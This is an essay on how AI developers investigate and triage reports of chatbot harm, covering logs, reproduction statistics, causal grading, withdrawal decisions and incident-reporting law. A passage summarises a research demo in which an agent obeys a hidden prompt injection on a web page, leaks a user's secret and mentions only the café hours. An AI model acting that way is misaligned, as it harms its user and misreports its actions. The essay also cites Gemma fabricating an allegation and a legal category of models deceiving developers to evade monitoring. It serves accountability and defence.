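The rules are different when a business builds its own chatbot on a developer's model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of such requests for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention," which keeps their prompts and the model's answers out of these logs, with a few exceptions such as suspected child abuse images. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic also kept such data for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules.

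A patient who got bad advice from a hospital's chatbot might therefore complain to OpenAI and learn that only the hospital could have the conversation, but the hospital may not have kept it. OpenAI offers large customers a service for downloading their employees' logs, but the service holds them for only 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to keep its own copies.

Thirty days of logs is enough to check a complaint about a single shocking answer, but not one about an injury that develops slowly. A person might follow bad dietary advice for three months before falling ill. By then a business customer's log would normally have expired, so the developer couldn't use it to tell whether the report was true. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period by default, extending that period if an investigation needs them, and setting longer periods for riskier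 uses, such as agents that help people with financial decisions.

Some deleted conversations may have survived because a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats, including deleted ones, during a copyright suit by The New York Times and others. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that this obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but that the company still stores some data from April to September of that year. OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations, so a person harmed that summer would probably need a court's help to get it.

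If somebody downloaded a model and ran it at home, the developer has no log of the conversation. The investigator has to examine the user's computer for the model file, the settings and any saved conversation. The user may have retrained the model or removed its safety features, and comparing the file's hash with the original's would show whether the file had changed. However, with the same file, software, hardware, settings and seed, an investigator may be able to reproduce the answer exactly, which is rarely possible with a commercial chatbot.

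### Why failing to reproduce an answer proves little

If a developer has no log, it is worth running the prompt again, but failing to reproduce the reported output is much weaker evidence against the report than it seems.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. The chance that the answer won't appear in 1,000 re-runs is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99%. But if people receive a billion answers under the same conditions, the harmful answer will appear about 10,000 times.

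If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small rates this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* runs produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

| Runs with no hits | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers that rate would allow in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
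| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

If the rate were higher than the bound, a test of that size would have found at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to produce the answer. Repeating a prompt with the same seed may produce the same text each time, in which case a thousand runs count as one. The runs must also reproduce the user's conditions. Allan Brooks's delusion developed over a million words of conversation, so entering his last question into a new chat a thousand times would reveal very little about what he saw.

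Someone also has to recognize the harmful answer when it appears. If a program checks the answers and catches only half of the harmful ones, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Searching stored logs is usually better than running more tests. A hundred million logged answers to similar questions would contain about 1,000 cases of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers, and these would come from real conversations, with their memories and odd phrasing.

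A developer that has the full conversation can also feed the disputed answer back into the model and see how likely the model was to choose each token. If every word was likely except the dose, somebody may have changed the dose. But a real answer from a faulty server could also fail this test. In August 2025, Anthropic's bugs sometimes made Claude's software choose tokens that a correctly working copy would almost never pick. The test therefore works best when the developer knows that the server was working correctly.

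Reproducing the reported output shows that the model can produce it, which is reason enough to fix the problem, but doesn't show that the model did so in the reported conversation.

### Did the answer cause the injury?

A log can prove that the model wrote the answer, but not that the answer caused the injury. The developer still has to find out whether the person read the answer, acted on it and would have done the same without it.

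Doctors face a similar problem when a patient gets sick after taking a drug. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden sort suspected drug reactions into six grades, based on the timing, the other possible causes and whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. Adapted to AI, the grades could look like this:

| Grade | Meaning for an alleged AI harm |
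|---|---|
| Certain | A reliable record confirms the answer, the person clearly acted on it, the injury is the kind that the act produces, and nothing else plausibly explains either |
| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could also explain what happened |
| Unlikely | The timing fits badly or another cause explains it better |
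| Conditional | Investigators need more evidence and can still get it |
| Unassessable | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can fill the gap |

A doctor can stop a drug to see whether the patient recovers, and occasionally restart it to see whether the symptoms return, but neither test is possible after a suicide. The top grade will therefore be rare for the most serious allegations, even when the chatbot's answers were terrible. A low grade also doesn't excuse the answer, since advice that would poison someone is a fault even if nobody follows it.

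#### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. He was thirsty but suspicious of the water he was offered, and within a day he was hallucinating. Doctors concluded that he had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many medicines contained bromide.

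The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The case contains two causal links that deserve different grades, the first being between the bromide and his illness. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he recovered over three weeks in hospital. He also had vitamin deficiencies and took an antipsychotic drug, which makes the cause harder to judge, but he was still well without the drug two weeks after discharge. "Certain" seems fair for the bromide poisoning, and at least "probable" for the psychosis.

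The link between ChatGPT and his decision to take bromide is much weaker. The doctors did not have a record of his conversation and wrote that they would never know for certain what answer he had received. They weren't sure whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

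That re-run makes the man's account more believable. It doesn't show what he asked, and the doctors thought the suggestion he read was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. He had also decided to give up chloride before ChatGPT suggested a substitute. On this evidence the second link is "possible," and the whole claim can't be graded higher than its weakest link.

The chat log could have raised or lowered the grade. If the patient had asked what to put on his food and ChatGPT had recommended bromide, "probable" would be reasonable. If he had asked about cleaning products, the answer might have been harmless in context, although he could still have taken the idea from it. The case report doesn't explain why the doctors had no access to the log. Under OpenAI's current rules, a saved conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it, so the patient might have been able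 to find it. While it was still worth looking for, "conditional" would have been a better label than "possible."

Some headlines went further than the doctors did. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticized the New York Post for blaming "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for the man's hallucinations. But its own summary says he replaced his salt "following AI advice," as though the advice had been verified. OpenAI's reply to Live Science also left open what ChatGPT had told the man. A spokesperson referred the publication to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

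The wording in such reports matters because readers tend to assume a cause when a doctor mentions a connection. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe their patient's psychosis as "AI-associated," which leaves open whether AI caused it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting framework addresses this problem by including a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. In the bromide case, even the most damaging log possible would have made ChatGPT only a contributing factor, since the man designed the experiment and bought the chemical himself.

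### Who gets to see the log?

Johnson & Johnson drew criticism for testing returned Tylenol capsules itself, but other people also had capsules they could test. Outsiders are less able to check an AI developer's findings because only the developer has the server log.

OpenAI used Adam Raine's complete chat history to defend itself in court in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It pointed out that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Those messages are relevant evidence of another cause, but they could also help his parents' case because they show that ChatGPT had information that he was vulnerable.

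About two weeks later, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Connecticut. The chats already public showed ChatGPT supporting his belief that people were spying on him, but no specific discussion of killing anyone. Fortune reported that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full chat history. OpenAI may have had a good reason, because the estate represented the victim and not the account holder. But outsiders had no way to find out which side the withheld messages would have helped.

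In a later case, victims, families and the British Columbia government sued OpenAI after 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI fought to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed, but on December 3 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered most of them released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

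OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law against disclosing electronic communications. Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT. Many of the messages had already appeared in the press. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice about making weapons, which the plaintiffs themselves had wanted to keep private.

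This was good for public knowledge, but it came almost ten months after the killings. Until then, people who wanted to know what ChatGPT had written depended on anonymous sources. Mother Jones had published some of the conversations that fall, but readers couldn't check whether the excerpts were representative.

#### The privacy reply

Developers answer that logs contain some of the most private things people write. When The New York Times sought to preserve ChatGPT data in the copyright suit, OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects conversations with a lawyer.

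The privacy argument is strongest against handing over the conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with a case. Still, a judge in the copyright suit ordered OpenAI to share 20 million logs with details that identified users removed. She thought that removing those details and restricting the logs' use by court order gave enough protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A sample like that could help researchers estimate how often a fault occurs, but it would be little use to a family looking for one conversation, because nobody could tell which one was theirs.

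Privacy is a poor reason to refuse users their own conversations. Deciding whether to release a conversation is harder when the user is dead or when it describes other people. In those cases, the developer could show the log to a court-appointed expert before deciding what to release. That would also be better than letting the developer's lawyers choose the excerpts.

#### Access for outsiders

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies give anonymized records of harmful conversations, both confirmed and borderline, to independent researchers and public health authorities through secure databases. Its researchers had to rely on people who volunteered their own logs, and they could reach only a limited number. Including borderline cases would help with the missing base rate, because a collection of only confirmed harms can't show how often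 similar conversations end well.

They also want companies to publish their methods. Developers often use language models to sort huge numbers of conversations, and these models make mistakes. A claim that only a tiny share of conversations went wrong may depend on what the model classifies as wrong.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) favors going further by regulating chatbots somewhat like medicines, with continuous monitoring and public reports of all adverse effects. It includes dozens of alarming cases but describes its evidence as anecdotal. Public reports would need a grading system like the WHO's, because otherwise a forged screenshot could count as much as a confirmed poisoning.

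It may be technically possible to investigate a conversation without reading it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a model inside protected hardware, so even the company cannot see what users write. In the demonstration, a user asks an AI agent for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's secret to a stranger. The agent follows the instruction but mentions only the opening hours in its answer.

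The system logs everything that leaves the protected area, and the user can read the log, so the user discovers the leak and complains. A second AI agent then examines the conversation inside the hardware and reports the malicious instruction to the company without including the secret. In one test, the logging made tasks take less than half a percent longer.

This answers much of the privacy objection, but the demonstration used invented data and the company would still choose the investigating agent. A model that followed a hidden instruction once might follow it again while investigating. An outside body could supply its own investigator, but only if the company agreed to run it.

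Without new hardware, a developer could take a more modest step: calculate a disputed log's hash as soon as it finds the log, and send the hash to the complainant or a regulator. The hash would reveal nothing about the conversation. If the case reached court years later, anyone could check whether the log had changed since the developer hashed it, though not whether somebody had altered it before then.

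## Which reports should a developer act on first, and when should it act before it knows?

A log search can settle a complaint in minutes, but a large developer may get thousands of complaints a day and must decide which to investigate first. Some describe a danger that could hurt other people before the developer has finished checking. A developer should rank reports by the harm they would involve if true, and it should often take a small precaution even when a report is probably false.

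### A procedure for triage

Sidhu and colleagues describe initial triage as separating genuine incidents from false positives and giving each one a severity level. AI companies have no standard way of doing either. Developers should judge severity first, because this takes a minute and doesn't require deciding whether the report is true. A developer that weeds out doubtful reports first will discard some that describe serious dangers because they are badly written.

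A basic procedure could look like this:

1. Watch every channel through which a report could arrive, including support messages, legal letters, the press office and social media.
2. Have a person quickly read any report that mentions death, injury, a child in danger or an AI agent acting on somebody else's computer, and ask how bad it would be if it were true. An hour is a reasonable target.
3. Group reports of the same event or the same fault.
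4. Give each group a named owner.
5. Set a time by which the owner must review the evidence and record a decision, even if the decision is to wait.

Reading the reports is the first step, and it is easy to neglect. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a way for people to contact them. It doesn't require anyone to read the messages, so a mailbox like HiPP's might satisfy it. A developer can test its channels by sending a realistic report every week and timing how long a person takes to open it.

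Some reports never reach the company. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to look for incidents in the media, research papers and public databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They also agree to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

A large developer will need software to pick out the urgent messages in the second step. If the software flags too many, staff will start to skim them, a problem Sidhu and colleagues expect to grow as AI systems do. If it flags too few, a dangerous report will sit in the ordinary queue. Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages each day would show how many the software misses.

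#### Counting reports

A developer should treat a thousand reposts of one screenshot as one report, because reposts don't make it more likely that the model wrote the advice in it. The developer should trace the earliest copy and contact the person who took the screenshot, since only that person can say which account it came from. It should still count the reposts, because they show how many people have seen the advice and might follow it.

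Reports from three strangers who each got the same wrong dose on different days are much stronger evidence than a thousand reposts of one report, provided that none of the three had heard of the others. A developer should therefore count independent reports and reposts separately.

Grouping reports can also hide separate causes. The complaints about Claude in August 2025, for example, turned out to have several. A group's owner should split it when the details don't fit together, and should keep every original message because an apparent duplicate may come from a second victim. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an open problem. For triage, a developer can avoid this problem by recording one fault with many events under it.

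#### The owner

Each report should have one owner who can order a temporary precaution without waiting for a meeting. Reports sent to a shared mailbox or forwarded to several departments usually have no owner. Someone other than the owner should be able to reopen the case, because a person who has dismissed a report is badly placed to notice if they were wrong.

### Which report comes first

Four things should decide the order: how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether it is still going on, and whether anyone can undo it. These examples are invented:

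| Report | Why it ranks where it does | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A parent writes that a chatbot gave ten times the safe dose and that a child has taken it | Possible death, still preventable for a few hours | Tell the parent to call emergency services, then look for the log |
| A widely shared screenshot shows the same wrong dose, and nobody reports an injury | Possible death, and anyone who asks could get the answer | Search the logs for similar answers |
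| A customer writes that an agent deleted a company's files | The damage has stopped, but backups may soon expire | Save the backups today |
| Hundreds of users complain of poor answers | Mostly minor harm, but it affects many people and continues | Compare quality before and after recent changes |

The first report takes priority over the second, even though it may describe only one victim, because the child could die if the developer waits an hour. Once someone has answered the parent, both reports lead to the same search.

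Developers should rank reports of harm that almost happened nearly as high as reports of harm that did. If the parent had noticed the error and given the right dose, the next child would still be in just as much danger. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

A report's credibility should decide how much work it gets, but low credibility alone shouldn't push a dangerous report to the bottom of the queue. An anonymous, misspelled message about an answer that could kill someone may deserve only a ten-minute log search, but that search should happen before anyone spends a day on a well-documented complaint about formatting. If the search supports the report, the report becomes credible and the developer can put more people on it.

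A developer shouldn't act on a report sooner because the person who made it is famous. A famous person's complaint may spread further and hurt the company more, so the press office has reason to prepare an answer, but the person's fame doesn't put more users in danger.

### A rule for acting early

Suppose a developer is considering a precaution such as switching off a feature. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true, *L* the loss that the precaution would prevent if it is true, and *C* the cost of taking the precaution needlessly. (*L* is a net figure, after subtracting what the precaution itself costs.) Acting saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it pays when

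*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *C* + *L* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the harm a precaution would prevent if the report is true equals what it could waste if the report is false, the report has to be more likely true than false to justify acting. If the harm prevented would be 99 times as large, a 1% chance that the report is true is enough.

For example, the FDA verified 166 of 1,714 tampering complaints in 1986, so *p* was about 0.097. Under the rule, acting is worthwhile if *L* / *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is 1,548 / 166, or about 9.3. A precaution that would waste $200,000 if the report were false would therefore have to prevent about $1.9 million of harm if the report were true.

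US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a report with the 1986 odds would justify risking about $1 million for a chance to save one life.

#### Why the historical share is only a starting point

The multiple of 9.3 depends on the year. It would be 5.4 with the FDA's share for 1983 and 3.8 with its share for 1992. All three figures treat unverified complaints as false, although some were probably true, so the real multiples were probably lower. The figures also describe complaints about food and medicine, not chatbots.

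Specific evidence can matter much more than the starting share of true reports. Odds, which compare the chance that a report is true with the chance that it is false, make this easiest to see. The 1986 odds were about 1 to 9.3. An investigator updates them by multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the report is true divided by its probability if the report is false.

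Suppose a second user reports nearly the same wrong dose before the first report becomes public, and the investigator judges this 20 times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't. The odds that the fault is real become 20 to 9.3, and *p* rises to about 68%. The precaution would then be worth taking even if the harm it could prevent were only half as large as the loss from taking it needlessly.

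Suppose instead that the developer searches complete logs for the right account and finds nothing, and that such a search would miss a real answer only one time in 50. The odds fall to about 1 to 470, a 0.2% chance. The developer could reasonably drop the precaution, unless the possible harm were enormous compared with the burden of keeping it.

People share a shocking screenshot just as readily when it is fake, so its thousandth repost has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds that the report is true. A new complaint made after heavy news coverage is slightly stronger evidence, but much weaker than one made before the coverage.

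These ratios are judgments, and two careful investigators could easily disagree by a factor of three. The rule is most useful when every reasonable guess gives the same answer. When the guesses give different answers, the developer should look for a less burdensome precaution or a quick test.

#### Cheap steps that can be reversed

If a precaution does a thousandth as much harm as it would prevent, the rule calls for taking it when the probability that the danger is real is about 0.1%. Pouring a Diet Pepsi into a glass was such a precaution. A developer might temporarily add a line to answers about painkillers telling people to check the dose on the package, and almost nobody would be worse off if the report turned out to be a hoax.

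The developer can also limit a reversible step to the time it needs to find out more. If a log search will take two hours, the developer only has to weigh the harm expected in those two hours against the disruption from a two-hour precaution. Whoever takes a permanent step, such as ordering the destruction of Chilean fruit in 1989, has to justify all of the losses at the outset.

#### Objections to the rule

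A company may estimate the numbers from its own accounts, where the harm to outsiders looks small. *L* and *C* should cover everyone's losses, including those of users a new filter wrongly blocks.

A more awkward objection is that the rule rewards hoaxers. If one screenshot is enough to switch off a feature, a prankster or a competitor can do it repeatedly. The developer should count this risk as part of *C*, which raises the threshold for visible measures. The risk is also a good reason to prefer small precautions that users barely notice, and to check reports quickly so that a forgery causes a few hours of disruption at most.

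The rule also relies on averages. A company can absorb many small losses, but saving money elsewhere can't make up for a mass poisoning, so for the very worst harms it makes sense to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### Choosing how much to withdraw

A developer rarely has to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. It has a range of measures, from mild to drastic:

| Measure | When it fits | Side effects |
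|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users can avoid the danger themselves | Many never see it, and the publicity can prompt copycats |
| Filter on certain questions or answers | The fault is narrow and recognizable | It blocks harmless questions, and some users find ways around it |
| Feature switched off | The fault lies in one tool, such as web browsing or memory | It interrupts work that depends on the tool |
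| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The older version's faults come back |
| Full withdrawal | The harm is severe and nothing narrower stops it | Everyone loses access, and some people move to a less safe product |

The developer can use several in turn, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the earlier version.

A full withdrawal can be hard on users. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model for commercial reasons, so many people objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some of the people who objected had come to depend on it emotionally. A sudden withdrawal for safety reasons could hurt the same people, who might be among the most vulnerable users.

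Temporary measures tend to become permanent. An engineer who adds a filter during a scare gets no credit for removing it later, and the users it wrongly blocks may not know why. Each measure should have an expiry date, so somebody has to argue for keeping it.

#### Google's partial withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. Until the fall of 2025, people could also try it on AI Studio, a Google website for programmers. On October 30, Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn first ran for the state senate in 1998, and she wrote that there had never been such an accusation or trooper. The links Gemma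 cited led to error pages or unrelated articles. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

Within two days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. It said on X that people who weren't developers had been using the site to ask factual questions, and that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer product. Google kept Gemma available to programmers through its API, which lets their software send questions to a model. Copies people had already downloaded also kept working.

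Google withdrew the model from one website, so news that it had "pulled" the model could easily give the wrong impression. Google did not discuss Blackburn's letter in its announcement, or confirm or dispute the answer she described. Her account was still very plausible, because small language models often invent facts and sources.

Removing Gemma from AI Studio fits the reason Google gave. It protected casual visitors, who might take an answer as fact, and the people they asked about. Professional programmers lost a convenient way to try the model but could still reach it. The removal was a weak response to the fault itself, because anyone with API access or a downloaded copy could probably still get an equally false answer about Blackburn or somebody else, and an app built on Gemma could pass that answer on to the public.

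A filter on Blackburn's name would have been narrower but worse, because it would have protected only her. A better option might have been to keep Gemma on the site and block questions about crimes by named people until Google had tested a fix. Google may have considered that and found it too easy to get around. Blackburn's position as a senator probably also affected how quickly Google acted. A private citizen with the same complaint would have deserved an equally quick response, and perhaps needed it more, because a senator can correct the record in public.

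### Floods of false reports

Triage gets harder when false reports take almost no effort to produce. The best-documented case involves curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security holes in curl. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has described in detail on his blog what happened when people began using chatbots to write the reports.

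In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop," meaning plausible text about security holes that didn't exist. Only about 5% of all submissions had identified a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. The project was getting only about two reports a week, but three or four members of its seven-person security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every one.

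By those figures, each report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. At a 5% success rate, the curl team, most of them volunteers with other jobs, had to spend 30 to 240 hours reading 20 reports to find one real vulnerability. At 15%, it would have taken 10 to 80 hours.

Reading every report was still worthwhile. At 5%, the threshold rule requires a possible loss at least 19 times the cost of checking, and a serious hole in software on billions of devices easily meets that. The team kept accepting reports but tried to discourage bad ones. In May 2025 it began asking submitters whether they had used AI and banning people who sent slop. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying rewards, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

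Rejecting every report written with AI would have been simpler, but it would have shut out many of the most useful reports the curl project ever got. That policy would have looked safe in May 2025, when Stenberg wrote that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help. Four months later, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and curl's developers fixed dozens of them. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was saying that so many of the reports were good that they took up hours of his day.

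Curl's maintainers have to study the code to refute a fake security hole, but a chatbot developer can use software to compare a user's transcript with the server log in seconds. The developer could do this automatically for every complaint that includes an account name and a date, so forged screenshots would take almost no staff time. A person would still have to check reports that lack those details or whose logs have expired.

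Copying curl's other defenses without considering who is complaining would be a mistake. A developer can reasonably ask security researchers to show that a fault is reproducible. A grieving parent can't do that, and may well use a chatbot to help write the complaint. The developer couldn't tell from the polished, machine-written prose whether the events happened.

### Protecting people who report in good faith

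Someone who reports a harmful answer often has to show it, and may have typed a dangerous question to get it. Automated misuse detection could then flag the account. A ban would be unfair to someone who was trying to help, and they could lose the transcript that proves the complaint. A developer should therefore exempt good-faith reporters from automatic bans, or at least have a person check for a recent complaint before suspending an account.

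*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favors clear protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, which are promises not to punish or sue researchers who test a product within agreed limits. California's governor commissioned the report, and SB 53 followed three months after it. The law protects employees who report dangers but offers nothing similar to outside researchers or ordinary users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protection as one difference between California's law and New York's.

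A promise of protection will attract some liars, so it should cover people who were merely wrong but not people who knew their report was false. A developer can ban someone if it has good evidence that they forged a screenshot, but a failed log search alone isn't enough. If honest people learn that they can lose their account over a mistake, they will stop reporting things they aren't sure about, including some that may be true.

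### What the law required in December 2026

Two laws required AI developers in general to report certain incidents in December 2026, and a third was weeks away from taking effect.

| Law | In force? | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not in practice until December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
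| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models that operate in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that follow the voluntary code agree to firmer deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days, an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60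 days after that.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, delayed the rules that define these systems until December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment doesn't mention a delay to Article 73, but a company can hardly have to report on a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the same two dates for the duty to report.

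The Omnibus also gives users' reports some legal weight. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers general image tools that can foreseeably produce such images if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include measures to "correct observed or reported misuse," so a provider that ignores reports of misuse risks violating the ban.

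Developers may fear that reporting an incident to the authorities will later count against them. The Commission has stated that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this duty as one for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but the statute uses the revenue test only for some other duties.

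Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
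- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

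Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required reports of AI incidents. That list is complete only for laws about AI in general, since in 2021 US road-safety regulators ordered makers of driverless cars to report crashes.

#### What falls outside these laws

Most alleged harms that reach a chatbot company would not have to be reported under SB 53. A single death after months of conversations with a chatbot is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and it isn't a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Claude's break-ins at real organizations probably wouldn't count either, because nobody was hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a single death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so the chatbot case might be reportable in the EU but not in California.

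The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start no earlier than when it learns the relevant facts. A warning in an unread mailbox may therefore not start either deadline. These laws can punish a developer for failing to report what it found, but they give it little reason to look harder for incidents.

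Members of the public can report directly to the authorities in California, and will be able to in New York. Both states must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. California's emergency office must publish anonymized totals for the legislature and the governor each year from January 2027, and New York's regulator must do so from 2028. If the totals include how many public reports officials examined and how many they confirmed, they would give a first official hint of how often such reports are true, at least for the rare and extreme cases the laws cover.

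## What should a developer say while the facts are uncertain?

While the facts are uncertain, a developer should tell the public what it has checked, what it doesn't know, how to stay safe and when it will give its next update. Telling a regulator about the incident doesn't help a user who has just seen a screenshot and wonders whether to follow the advice in it. The developer should not deny a report until it has checked the record that could prove the denial wrong.

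If one person has complained and nobody else seems to be in danger, a private reply from the developer is enough, and it avoids publicity that could prompt copycats. The developer should speak publicly when other users could be hurt or when the claim is already spreading.

### How earlier statements aged

| Speaker and claim | What the speaker knew | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| FDA spokesman, October 1982: nobody tampered with Tylenol at the factories | The task force had not yet visited one | The evidence supported the claim |
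| FBI, February 1986: no evidence of tampering, but it remains possible | A woman had died and her bottle contained cyanide | Within days the FBI concluded that somebody probably had tampered |
| FDA, March 1989: the call about poisoned grapes is a hoax | Inspectors had found nothing over a weekend | Within a week a laboratory reported cyanide in two grapes |
| FDA commissioner, June 17, 1993: nobody has proved any Pepsi report | Inspectors had found no syringe in any can they opened | Still true |
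| Pepsi, June 21, 1993: the stories "were a hoax" | Some people had confessed, but not the first couple | Nobody has explained the first can |
| Google, May 2024: three kinds of answer "never appeared" | Google could check its own systems | The denial stands, but outsiders can't check it |
| Elon Musk, July 2025: Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Users had been goading it | Three days later xAI blamed its own update |
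| Anthropic, August 2025: a software rollout made one Claude model worse | Engineers had found one fault | Anthropic described further bugs in September |

The FBI soon reached a different conclusion from the one its first statement suggested. But it had nothing to retract, because its agents had described their evidence and warned that it might be incomplete. Pepsi and the FDA's commissioner spoke about the same syringes four days apart, and only Pepsi claimed to know that every story was false.

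A statement can also turn out right by luck, as the FDA spokesman's did in 1982. A fair judgment depends on what the speaker knew at the time.

### "We have found no evidence"

A developer can truthfully say "we have found no evidence that our model wrote this" after a thorough search or before anyone has looked, and readers can't tell which.

Suppose that a report has a 10% chance of being true before the developer searches its logs, and that the search finds nothing:

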